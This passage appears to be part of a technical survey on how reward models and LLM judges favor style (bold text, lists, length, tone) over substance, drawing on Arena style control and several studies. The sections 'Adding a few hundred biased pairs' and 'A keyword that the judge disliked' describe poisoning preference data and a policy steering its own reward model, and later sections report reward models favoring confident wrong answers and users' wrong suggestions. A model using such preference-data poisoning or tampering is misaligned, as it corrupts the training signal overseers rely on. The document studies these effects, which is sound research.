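In Zhang and colleagues' data, both GPT-4 and people favored responses with emojis and links, but the human preferences were small enough that chance could largely account for them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 prefers these features and that people do not, though GPT-4's preference for emojis is clear only in AlpacaEval.

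GPT-4 labeled both AlpacaEval and UltraFeedback, yet the gap for bold text is far larger in AlpacaEval. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's instructions explain the difference. For UltraFeedback, it first scored each answer on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, which leaves less room for a general impression. But the answers in the two datasets also differ. AlpacaEval's come from 258 models of very uneven ability, and Zhang and colleagues found that some of the top-ranked models use bold text in more than 80% of their answers. If the better models wrote most of the bold answers, a judge that chose only on quality would still pick many of them.

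The preference labels predicted FsfairX's preferences much better than Zephyr's. FsfairX was trained on RLHFlow-Preference, where bold text, lists, links and affirmative openings were more common in preferred answers, and emojis and exclamation marks were more common in rejected ones. In the deletion test, FsfairX's preferences went the same way for all six patterns. Zephyr, which was trained on UltraFeedback, disfavored bold text and emojis and favored exclamation marks, each time against the direction of its data, and it was neutral on lists. Zephyr's score is the implicit reward of a DPO policy, which may behave differently from an explicit reward model, and a reward model can also inherit preferences from its base model.

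Outsiders can run these checks only on open data. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. So nobody outside the leading companies can tell how strongly those companies' raters favor lists.

### Separating style from model strength in Arena votes

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to its users' votes, with one strength per model. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the site's operators added style to that formula:

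P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models, and the four z terms are the differences between the two answers in length, lists, headers and bold text. The regression estimates the γ coefficients together with the strengths. When a model wins partly because its answers are long, the regression attributes some of its success to length rather than to the model's strength.

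Each difference is relative to the pair's total. For length, it is (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), so a 20-token gap counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. A final normalization puts the four features on a comparable scale.

The next table shows the coefficients with different sets of controls. The last row comes from LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), which added controls for emojis and tone.

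| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length and Markdown (2024) | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Length, Markdown, emojis and tone (2025) | 0.238 | 0.020 | 0.029 | 0.014 |

When two models are equally strong, an answer that is longer by one normalized unit has a 56% chance of winning the vote, while an answer with the same lead in lists has a 50.8% chance. Adding length to the regression reduces the coefficient for lists by almost three-quarters and the coefficient for bold text by two-thirds. Most of the apparent preference for formatting among Arena's voters is therefore hard to distinguish from a preference for longer answers.

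Bold answers won at least 63% of the Chatbot Arena pairs in which only one answer was bold, but little of that advantage remains after accounting for length and the models' strengths. Going from no bold text to some is the largest difference the scale allows, so it may count as more than one unit, but even at three units the 2024 coefficient would add less than 0.06 points. The recent reward model Skywork-V2-8B adds an average of 0.39 points for bold text on a broad mix of prompts. The two estimates come from different methods, but they suggest that the reward model rewards bold text more than Arena's voters do.

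Small coefficients can still change a ranking, because many models have similar scores. Controlling for length and Markdown lowered GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Formatting mattered more than length for Claude 3 Opus, which rose to 8th when only Markdown was controlled for but only to 14th when only length was.

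LMSYS warned that the analysis is observational. A model's strength is an average over all its answers, so it can't account for one answer being better than the model's usual work. For example, when a model writes out its reasoning, its answer becomes longer and often better, and the regression attributes some of the improvement to length. The effect of length alone may therefore be smaller than 0.249.

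For the 2025 version, Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes and negative ones in 78%. These raw rates include the effects of length and model strength. In the regression, the coefficients were 0.029 for a very positive tone, −0.026 for neutral and −0.043 for negative, all much smaller than the one for length. The coefficient for emojis was −0.004, so voters were nearly indifferent to them. Models with an expressive style, such as Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, dropped in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose.

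Surprisingly, very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time. LMArena's example of a very negative answer bluntly but correctly tells a user that a question about transporting Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge is nonsense. Some of the answers labeled very negative may therefore have deserved to win for correcting the user.

The operators still use the method, with changes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in August 2025 the leaderboard for search-based answers went back to the ordinary formula by default, because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from comparisons that interrupt an existing conversation. These votes favored the answer on the left and models from the same organization as the model that had written the earlier replies, so Arena added a term for each effect. A style-controlled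 ranking for text remains in use. When the user andreferretti reported in *Text style control is out of sync* that Gemini 3.5 Flash was missing from its public data, a maintainer added the model.

### How LLM judges differ from people

When an LLM judge replaces human raters, the labels reflect the judge's preferences. In Zhang and colleagues' deletion test, GPT-4 Turbo favored all six patterns. It picked the version with emojis in 86.75% of pairs and the version with links in 87.25%. No people judged the same pairs, so the closest human comparison is Arena's voters, who were nearly indifferent to emojis.

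Bharadwaj and colleagues had people and three model judges compare the same pairs of responses. The judges disagreed most with the human majority on length and vagueness.

These judges are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But many datasets that developers still use contain labels from GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, so the older judges' preferences can persist even after newer judges replace them.

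In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) tested whether LLM judges' preferences correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. They assembled a large collection of existing tests, SOS-Bench (short for Substance Outweighs Style), and found no correlation. That is a good reason not to treat a judge's verdict as a summary of quality. It doesn't by itself show that style is the cause, since a judge may also reward real merits that the tests leave out.

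People make some of the same mistakes as reward models. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowdworkers, experts and language models to judge machine-written answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors sometimes got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Noticing a factual error takes more knowledge or effort than noticing that an answer is short.

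### Adding a few hundred biased pairs

Counts and regressions show that style and labels are correlated. To test whether the labels cause a reward model's preference, Zhang and colleagues changed the labels and trained new reward models.

They started with UltraFeedback and kept the 71,600 pairs in which GPT-4's scores for the two answers differed by more than 1 point. They then removed every sample that contained the pattern under study and added a small number of biased pairs to this clean baseline. In each biased pair, the preferred answer had bold text or a list, and the rejected answer was the same text with the pattern removed. They trained a Llama 3 8B reward model on each mixture and gave it the 200-pair deletion test.

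The percentages of added data correspond to about 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 pairs.

| Biased pairs added | Picks bold | Picks lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% (about 100) | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% (about 250) | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% (about 500) | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% (about 1,000) | – | 79.5% |

Zhang and colleagues first measured the effects of bold text and lists separately, training each model with added pairs of only one kind. About 500 bold pairs raised the preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%. The preference for lists rose faster at first, with 100 pairs producing most of the change, and then leveled off. A final model, trained with 0.70% bold pairs and 1.40% list pairs, picked the bold version 83% of the time and the list version 80%. Zhang and colleagues used twice as many list pairs in that mixture because bold text tended to dominate when the amounts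 were equal.

So few pairs can have such a large effect because the two answers in each pair differ only in formatting, so the training loss can fall only if the reward model gives points for formatting. In an ordinary pair, the answers differ in many ways, and giving points for any of them can reduce the loss. The baseline also had no formatted answers left to counteract this effect. In a dataset where bold text often appears in rejected answers, 500 pairs would probably do less.

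The experiment still matters in practice because developers combine preference data from many sources. One small source with consistent formatting can determine how a reward model treats a pattern that is rare in the others. Bold text is rare in several open datasets, appearing in about 3% of answers in UltraFeedback and 2% in RLHFlow-Preference.

The clean baseline's reward model had seen no bold text in training but still picked the bold version 57.5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that deleting formatted samples doesn't fully remove the preference. With 200 pairs, though, 57.5% is at the edge of what chance would produce. In a later run of theirs, a reward model trained after a similar deletion picked the bold version 49% of the time. If any preference survives deletion, it is weak, and the base model is a likely source, since Llama 3 8B uses bold text in over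 half of its own answers to the AlpacaEval prompts.

### From a mild imbalance to a strong preference

Zhang and colleagues also trained a reward model on UltraFeedback pairs without adding or deleting anything. UltraFeedback has a modest imbalance toward bold text and lists, at least about 55% for each. The reward model picked the bold version in 89% of test pairs and the list version in 92.5%. The training pairs had to differ by more than 1 point in GPT-4's scores, so their imbalance may have been somewhat larger than the full dataset's, but hardly enough to match those figures.

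Much of this jump comes from the way the test counts choices. Suppose raters prefer lists 55% of the time and a reward model learns exactly that preference by giving lists a bonus of 0.2 points. When two answers differ only in list formatting, the version with the list always scores 0.2 points higher, so the skew rate is 100%. The model's predicted preference is still 55%, the same as the raters'. Similarly, in the Skywork data, a bonus of 0.64 points would reproduce the 65.5% in the labels and put the structured version ahead in every matched pair.

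A high skew rate is therefore weak evidence that a reward model has amplified its raters' taste. Bharadwaj and colleagues offer more direct evidence from the controlled pairs. For each of five features (length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness), they calculated how strongly the difference between two answers correlated with which one people chose, and with which one the reward models chose. The average correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models.

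They describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the reward models' choices as of people's. This compares only the sizes of the correlations, and part of the difference is expected. People disagree with one another and with themselves, which pulls any correlation toward zero, while a reward model makes the same choice each time. The change of sign is harder to explain this way, because random disagreement can weaken a dislike but doesn't turn it into a preference.

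The averages also combine very different results for individual features. The reward models' skew rates were close to people's for structure and flattery but much higher for jargon and vagueness.

The preference for lists shows how hard it is to choose the right baseline for measuring amplification. The labels in the Skywork sample favored structure 65.5% of the time, while the reward models picked the structured version in 89.5% of controlled pairs. People's preference for structure rose similarly when they compared controlled pairs, so the gap between the two figures doesn't establish that the models amplified it. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that a feature becomes more noticeable when nothing else differs. In ordinary pairs, differences in answer quality often outweigh the formatting.

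### A keyword that the judge disliked

A reward model can learn to favor a feature that the rater dislikes if the feature keeps appearing in better answers. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee demonstrated this with the word "AI" in *Alignment Tampering* (2026). They trained a Qwen2.5-7B model to respond to prompts containing "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned AI or a poor answer that did not.

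They then collected preferences in the usual way. The model wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers formed a pair. Only the chosen answer contained the keyword in 41.2% of the pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12%. The figures were similar when people did the labeling, at 36.1% and 1.3%.

In pairs with similar content where only one version mentioned AI, GPT-4.1 picked the version that didn't mention it 79.4% of the time. But the reward model trained on GPT-4.1's labels gave the higher score to the version that mentioned AI in 76.9% of 1,000 such pairs, by an average of 0.61 points. Four outside reward models that had not been trained on these labels preferred the version that didn't mention AI, so the preference for mentioning it came from the new training data.

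The effect depended on how strongly the keyword was linked to quality. Hahm and colleagues repeated the experiment with keyword answers that were only slightly better than the others. In 22.6% of pairs only the chosen answer had the keyword, and in 0.7% only the rejected answer did. Best-of-16 sampling with the resulting reward model raised the share of answers with the keyword from 11% to 33%. When the two kinds of answer were equally good, the share did not rise.

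Hahm and colleagues also mixed different amounts of the biased data into an ordinary preference dataset. Best-of-n began to favor the keyword when 5% of the pairs had it only in the chosen answer, but not at 3%. Zhang and colleagues needed less than 1% to produce a formatting bias, probably because their added pairs differed only in formatting. The answers in Hahm and colleagues' pairs also differed in quality, so the reward model could attribute part of the preference to quality.

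Hahm and colleagues set this up deliberately and leave open whether the same thing happens in ordinary training. It could if the stronger models in a dataset tend to use headings and bold text. Raters who look only for correct and complete answers would then keep choosing formatted ones, and the reward model would learn to reward the formatting. Asking the raters whether they like bold text would not reveal the problem.

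### Should a reward model favor structure?

The argument for leaving reward models' preference for lists alone is that people share it. On structure, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of Bharadwaj and colleagues' controlled pairs. The people who judged these pairs chose with some care. They were experienced online raters in the United States and Britain who had to explain each choice in writing and were paid on the assumption that a submission took about four minutes. Lists help readers find one item among several, so a reward model that ignored structure would ignore something readers value.

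The 15% disagreement rate is not clearly lower than chance would produce. If people and a reward model each picked the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, but for unrelated reasons, they would disagree in about 19%, and with only 100 pairs the difference could be noise. Most people preferred the plain version in only about ten pairs, too few to show whether the reward models favor prose on questions that call for it. The result is evidence of a general liking for lists on short factual questions, but not much evidence about other kinds of request.

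A preference that is right on average can still be wrong for many prompts. Suppose that 80% of the training prompts are factual questions, on which 75% of people prefer a list, and 20% are personal messages, on which only 25% do. People would then choose the list 65% of the time overall, close to the figure in the Skywork sample. A reward model that treated lists the same way for every prompt would add 0.62 points for a list. On personal messages, it would rank the list above prose whenever the answers were otherwise equal, although 75% of people would prefer prose.

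Actual reward models do take some account of the prompt, as Skywork-V2-8B's scores for lists showed, but the same model's bonus for triple spaces in some conversations suggests that this doesn't guarantee sensible preferences. Users' response to style also changes with the task, and Arena stopped controlling for style by default on its search leaderboard because of that finding.

Zhang and colleagues point out that developers want to satisfy real users but rely on a small group of labelers. Lambert notes that professional workforces now produce much of the data for the most popular models, and lists as an open question how their workplace affects their choices. A paid rater comparing answers to someone else's question has no use for either answer and so may give more weight to appearance. Arena's voters write their own questions, which may be one reason formatting had little effect on their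 votes once the regression controlled for length.

Even a user's own choice may be a poor guide to what serves that user. Raters in studies by Hosking and colleagues and by Wu and Aji sometimes overlooked or forgave factual errors. Lambert mentions that people can think a model is less intelligent when it replies too fast. Such choices reflect first impressions, which a neat layout improves whether or not the content is good.

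None of these studies measured what readers got out of the formatted answers. A direct test would randomly assign people to read the same content as prose or as a list, then measure how much they understood, how long they took and how many planted errors they caught. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials on length and Markdown, although votes would again be the natural outcome to record. If lists helped readers understand more without hiding errors, the preference shared by people and reward models would be justified for that kind of question. If readers only felt better informed, training an assistant with a reward model that matched the human majority on every pair could still make its answers worse.

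## How stable the preferences are across reward models

Reward models trained on different data may well score style differently, since a few hundred biased pairs were enough to give a new reward model a strong preference for bold text. Reward models can also differ in base model and in type, such as scalar or pairwise, and even a single reward model can show different preferences on different test prompts. Most published comparisons change several of these factors at once. For example, FsfairX and Skywork-Critic had opposite preferences on emojis, but they differ in both type and training data.

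The table lists the closest available comparison for each source of variation.

| What varies | Closest comparison | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| Test prompts | Skywork-V2-8B on math problems and on general requests | Nothing about the reward model |
| Base model | Three Skywork-V2 models, built on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-0.6B | Size, for the smallest |
| Preference data | Skywork-V2-8B and the AllenAI model, both built on Llama 3.1 8B | Training settings |
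| Type of reward model | Scalar reward models and LLM judges on the same answer pairs | Base model, size and training data |

### Length on math questions

Length shows the clearest reversal between an older reward model and newer ones. Fein and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct attempt each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, 100 times. For each problem, they picked one correct and one incorrect solution, which averaged 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then rewrote the correct solutions to be wordier, averaging 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

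| Reward model | Correct answer concise | Correct answer verbose | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5 | 83.7 | +34.2 |
| Skywork-V2-8B (Llama 3.1) | 75.2 | 67.7 | −7.5 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-0.6B version | 79.3 | 67.5 | −11.8 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-8B version | 84.9 | 71.0 | −13.9 |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | −25.0 |

DeBERTa did no better than chance when the solutions were of similar length, so its 83.7% reflects a preference for long answers rather than an ability to find correct ones. The four newer models did worse when the correct solution was verbose. Fein and colleagues think this is because the training data was curated to remove the old preference for length and overcorrected it. That is plausible, but they did not test it by training a model without the curation.

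Some penalty for wordiness is reasonable. The rewriting prompt asked for more explanation and context, which a grade-school problem rarely needs, and the rewriter may also have introduced mistakes. By Fein and colleagues' standard, the penalty becomes a bias when it puts a correct answer below a wrong one. Verbosity made the AllenAI model rank answers this way on at least a quarter of the problems.

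Reward models from 2024 don't all penalize length. The four that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested picked the longer version of an answer 60.1% of the time, while people picked it 33.7% of the time. The questions were short and came from Chatbot Arena, and the longer versions also added some content, so the difference from the math results could come from the prompts, the edits or the training data.

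### The same reward model on other prompts

Skywork-V2-8B penalized verbose math solutions, but its scores on RewardBench 2 correlate positively with answer length (Spearman's ρ = 0.267). Both results can be true because the correlation pools answers to many different prompts.

Suppose a question about a single fact gets answers of 20 and 40 words, which score 1.0 and 0.8. A request for an essay gets answers of 300 and 400 words, which score 3.0 and 2.8. The longer answer to each prompt scores 0.2 points lower. But the essays are longer than the factual answers and score higher, so the rank correlation between length and score across all four answers is +0.6. This can happen with the Bradley–Terry loss because it depends only on score differences between answers to the same prompt.

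Pooling answers across prompts can make the correlation between length and reward much larger. In their best-of-n tests, Fein and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each of 512 general requests from AlpacaEval and 64 solutions to each of 807 GSM8K problems. For the AlpacaEval answers, the absolute value of the correlation averaged 0.316 across the five reward models when the answers were pooled, but only 0.10 within individual prompts.

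| Reward model | RewardBench 2, pooled | AlpacaEval, within prompts | GSM8K, within prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (2023) | 0.611 | 0.168 | 0.297 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-0.6B version | 0.465 | 0.088 | −0.024 |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.369 | −0.061 | 0.030 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-8B version | 0.296 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| Skywork-V2-8B (Llama 3.1) | 0.267 | 0.134 | 0.022 |

The pooled figures are Spearman correlations and the others are Pearson correlations, so small differences between columns mean little. The AllenAI model's change of sign is still notable. Within a typical AlpacaEval prompt, the model slightly favored shorter answers, although its pooled correlation of 0.369 would suggest that best-of-n returns longer ones.

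Skywork-V2-8B mildly favored longer answers even within AlpacaEval prompts, so pooling doesn't fully explain its length preference. Longer answers to general requests are often more complete. On GSM8K, its within-prompt correlation with length was close to zero, yet padding a solution lowered the model's accuracy by 7.5 points, so a single figure for "length bias" can't describe all of its behavior. Solutions that naturally differ in length may also differ in how much work they show, whereas padding mostly added words to solutions that were already complete.

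### One recipe, three base models

The Skywork-V2 models share their training pipeline, so the differences between them should come mostly from their base models. The comparison has to use choices or correlations instead of raw points, because the models score on very different scales. On RewardBench 2, the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers ranges from 3.65 to 20.22 points across the three models.

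| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in math accuracy when the correct answer is verbose (points) | −7.5 | −13.9 | −11.8 |
| Change in accuracy when the correct answer is hedged (points) | −27.1 | −23.1 | −30.6 |
| Correlation between preferred confidence label and correctness | 0.350 | 0.182 | 0.068 |

All three reward models penalize verbose math solutions and hedged correct answers, so these preferences don't depend on one particular base model. The Llama version penalizes verbosity about half as much as the Qwen3-8B version but penalizes hedging slightly more, so neither base model is generally less biased.

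The two models of similar size differ more on the confidence labels, and the margins of error are about 0.01, so sampling noise can't explain the difference. The AllenAI model, also built on Llama but trained on different data, has a correlation of 0.27, which is closer to that of the Llama version of Skywork-V2 than to that of either Qwen version. With only two Llama models and two Qwen models, this is weak evidence that the model family matters.

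Bharadwaj and colleagues report only averages over four reward models, so their study doesn't show how preferences vary between them. The appendix lists the models' bases as Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. All four were trained on version 0.2 of the Skywork data, so separate results would have allowed a comparison across bases. An average skew rate of 47.5% for jargon could come from four models with almost no preference, or from two that reward jargon and two that penalize it.

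The training recipes differ too. The two smaller models are "generalizable reward models" (GRMs), whose training is also designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text. Their training data also included a large mixture of other preference data. A breakdown by model would still be useful, because each recipe appears once with a Llama base and once with a Gemma base.

### One base model, different preference data

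Skywork-V2-8B and the AllenAI reward model both started from Llama 3.1 8B, but the AllenAI model lost 25.0 points of accuracy on verbose math solutions, compared with 7.5 for Skywork-V2-8B. This 17.5-point gap is wider than any among the three Skywork-V2 models. The two models also differed in their training data. Skywork-V2-8B was trained on 26 million preference pairs, while Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, trained the AllenAI model on about 350,000, of which GPT-4o labeled 270,000.

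The AllenAI model also sided with a user's wrong suggestion more often, 58% of the time compared with 31%. It was the only model that favored hedged wrong answers over direct ones on PlausibleQA. In these tests, changing the data and training settings could reverse a preference for direct wrong answers, but changing the base model did not. The two teams used different training settings, which may account for part of the difference.

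Malik and colleagues had tighter control because they trained 120 reward models themselves, using several base models and data mixtures. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the base, replacing their Tulu preference data with Skywork's older 80,000 pairs lowered accuracy on factual errors from 75.4% to 62.5% and raised accuracy at picking the on-topic answer from 76.2% to 92.3%. Keeping the Skywork data and switching the base to Qwen2.5 7B Instruct changed these scores less, to 60.6% and 83.4%. In mathematics, changing the base mattered more than changing the data.

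These figures are for the best training settings found for each combination, and they measure accuracy rather than style. However, when a reward model misses more factual errors, its choices depend more on other features, including style. Running the deletion test for bold text on the same models would show directly whether the training data or the base model has more influence on formatting preferences.

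### Scalar models and judges

The effect of reward model type is the hardest of the four to isolate. Bharadwaj and colleagues' LLM judges favored flattery much more than their scalar reward models did on the same answer pairs, so the prompts and edits can't explain the difference. But the judges were large commercial models that received only an instruction, and the reward models were smaller open models trained on preference pairs. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the difference came from giving a score instead of a verdict.

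The same problem affects the possible link between pairwise comparison and a preference for emojis. Testing the link would require training a scalar model and a pairwise model from the same base on the same pairs, which none of the studies discussed here did.

### Model-style sensitivity

The preferences discussed so far concern specific features, such as length or hedging. A reward model might also respond to a particular language model's overall style, including word choices and habits that nobody has listed. Fein and colleagues call this model-style sensitivity and measure it without specifying any features.

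For a language model m, they first compute how likely m finds an answer, per byte of text:

s(m) = log P(answer | prompt, under m) / number of bytes in the answer

Dividing by bytes avoids a problem with tokens, since language models split text into tokens in different ways. A plain, predictable answer is likely under almost every language model, so the next step subtracts what is common to them:

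Δs(m) = s(m) − median of s over the other language models in the panel

If an answer has a value of −0.40 under Qwen2.5 7B and the panel median is −0.55, then Δs is +0.15, and the answer is more typical of Qwen2.5 7B than of the panel overall. The sensitivity is the Spearman correlation between Δs(m) and the reward. A positive correlation means answers more typical of m tend to score higher.

Fein and colleagues used ten language models and 4,800 answers to 2,400 real user prompts. The answers came from 24 language models. The table shows five of the ten correlations for each reward model, and the average absolute value of all ten.

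| Reward model | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-8B (Llama 3.1) | 0.25 | −0.04 | 0.19 | −0.21 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-8B version | 0.24 | −0.02 | 0.17 | −0.12 | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-0.6B version | 0.37 | −0.20 | 0.10 | −0.12 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.27 | −0.11 | 0.11 | 0.01 | −0.12 | 0.08 |
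| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (2023) | 0.18 | −0.07 | −0.01 | 0.16 | −0.23 | 0.10 |

The correlations average about 0.1 in size. Squaring a correlation gives a rough measure of the share of variation it accounts for, so 0.1 corresponds to about 1% of the variation in reward ranks. Fein and colleagues put the stronger individual correlations at 0.2 to 0.4, or 4% to 16% of the variation, and the largest is 0.37, or about 14%. The correlations remained significant when the researchers used the panel's mean instead of its median, normalized by tokens or characters, or changed the panel's members.

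All five reward models gave higher scores to answers in the style typical of Qwen2.5 7B. Answers in the style of Llama 2 7B got lower scores from the Skywork-V2 models and higher scores from DeBERTa, while the AllenAI model showed no difference. The three Skywork-V2 models had similar preferences despite their different base models, and Skywork-V2-8B differed from the AllenAI model even though they share a base. This suggests that a reward model's stylistic preferences depend more on its preference data than on its base model.

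Fein and colleagues describe the correlations as contamination of the reward by style, but their method doesn't hold quality constant. Qwen2.5 7B is much more capable than Qwen2.5 0.5B, so answers that look more like the larger model's may be better, and the rewards for the two models differ in the direction this would predict. Quality can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 3 12B is also capable and its correlations were all between −0.09 and 0.01. The measure also pools answers to different prompts, as the RewardBench 2 length correlation does. It is best read as an upper limit on how much of the reward follows a particular model's style.

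Malik and colleagues found that reward models have a slight tendency to favor the style of their own base model. They had reward models with different bases rank answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked their own base's answers somewhat higher than reward models with other bases did, and this held for each set of training data separately. Training on Tulu data, which includes answers from a Tulu model, also raised the ranking of Tulu's answers.

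Fein and colleagues' correlations give little support to the idea that reward models prefer their own base model's style. The Qwen3-0.6B reward model had a correlation of −0.05 with its base's style, lower than the other four reward models had with that style. The two studies measure different things, since Malik and colleagues ranked answers that the base itself had written. Any such preference seems to be small.

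### What reward models inherit from pretraining

Christian and colleagues (2026) found stronger evidence of inheritance in a study of one-word answers. They measured values expressed in words such as "freedom" and "love", not formatting or tone, but the study is relevant here because they tested whether preferences from a base model survive preference training.

The researchers tested six reward models built on Llama and four built on Gemma, using words from dictionaries that psychologists had compiled for categories of values. One dictionary separates "agency", which covers individual achievement, from "communion", which covers relationships. On the 27 questions about the best thing ever, the Llama-based models leaned toward agency and the Gemma-based models toward communion. These leanings reversed on the 27 questions about the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to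 0.43 standard deviations.

On average, both Gemma-based and Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the difference was larger for Gemma-based models. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in the probabilities that the underlying language models gave to these words, both before and after instruction tuning. They also treated the difference between two language models as a reward, as DPO does. If p is a token's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama, they score it as

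½ × (p + q) × (log q − log p)

The weight in front keeps tokens that neither model would write from dominating the result. For the small versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" second lowest. The double asterisk that opens bold text scored lowest, which means that Gemma was much more likely than Llama to begin its one-word answer in bold. This formatting difference almost disappeared with larger Gemma models. It is the study's only result on formatting, and it concerns language models rather than reward models.

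To test whether preference data remove the inherited difference, the researchers trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the same pairs with the same settings. With 77,000 Skywork pairs, the difference shrank during roughly the first third of training and then stayed about the same. They also trained on between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset. The difference was smaller with more data and had mostly disappeared at around 100,000 pairs.

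That result didn't extend to every model. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B favored communion even more than the Gemma one, and it still differed from the other two with the largest amount of data. Two existing GRMs also clearly differed after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their training is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its preferences, but Christian and colleagues did not test this separately.

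Christian and colleagues conclude that choosing a base model is a choice about values as well as performance. It is still unclear whether that choice also affects formatting preferences. Preference data may override an inherited preference for bold text more easily than inherited values, since Zhang and colleagues changed the preference for bold text sharply with about 500 pairs. However, those pairs isolated formatting, which ordinary preference data rarely do.

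### Matching the reward model and the policy

The base model can also affect how useful a reward model is in training. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO. Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were fine-tuned separately from the same pretrained model. The table compares three reward models trained on the same pairs with the same learning rate for one pass through the data.

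| Reward model started from | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 score | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, first version | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, second version | 71.9 | 55.7 | 55.8 |

Each column averages a different set of tasks, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. Before PPO, the policy scored 54.1. PPO with the reward model that shared the policy's starting point raised this by 6.3 points. PPO with the other two reward models raised it by 0.4 and 1.7 points, even though they had better benchmark scores and picked better answers in best-of-16 sampling. Lowering the KL penalty didn't remove the gap.

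All three reward models share the same pretraining, so this result must come from the later fine-tuning of their starting models. Fein and colleagues suggest that model-style sensitivity could be partly responsible, but neither team tested that, and the PPO scores don't separate style from ability. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own starting model, rather than using the finished reward model.

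### Which preferences recur

The next table lists the main preferences measured so far. "Recurs" means that most of the tested reward models share the direction of the preference, though its strength may vary between them.

| Preference | Across reward models | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text over plain | Recurs, except in the implicit reward of one DPO policy | No comparison of bases with the same data |
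| Lists over prose | Mostly recurs, but is near zero for some models and prompts | Few prompts that call for prose |
| Emojis, exclamation marks and links | Change sign | Cause of the differences |
| Longer answers | Change sign between reward models and between prompts | Effect of length without added content |
| Direct wrong answers over hedged ones | Recurs in 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark | Longer or more informative hedges |
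| The manner of Qwen2.5 7B | Recurs in all five reward models tested | Control for answer quality |
| The manner of Llama 2 7B or Gemma 2 9B | Changes sign | Control for answer quality |
| Flattery, jargon and vague wording | Known mainly as averages over four reward models | Results for each model |
| Triple spaces and "Hope this helps!" | Tested in one reward model | Any second reward model |
| Headers | Not tested separately from other formatting | A controlled test |

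## How training turns a small preference into a writing habit

Training with a reward model that scores lists slightly higher can produce a policy that writes them almost every time. How often the policy ends up writing lists depends on how strongly training optimizes for the reward and how often the policy wrote them before training.

### The optimum of KL-penalized training

The training objective, average score minus β times the distance from the starting policy, has an exact solution. If π₀(y) is the probability that the starting policy writes answer y, and r(y) is that answer's reward, the best possible policy is

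π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. High-scoring answers become more likely, and a smaller β makes the change larger.

Suppose that 20% of the starting policy's answers use lists, that a list adds 0.5 to the reward, and that the answers otherwise earn the same reward. The odds of a list start at 20 to 80, or 0.25, and training to the optimum multiplies them by exp(0.5/β).

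| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 0.25 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 97% |

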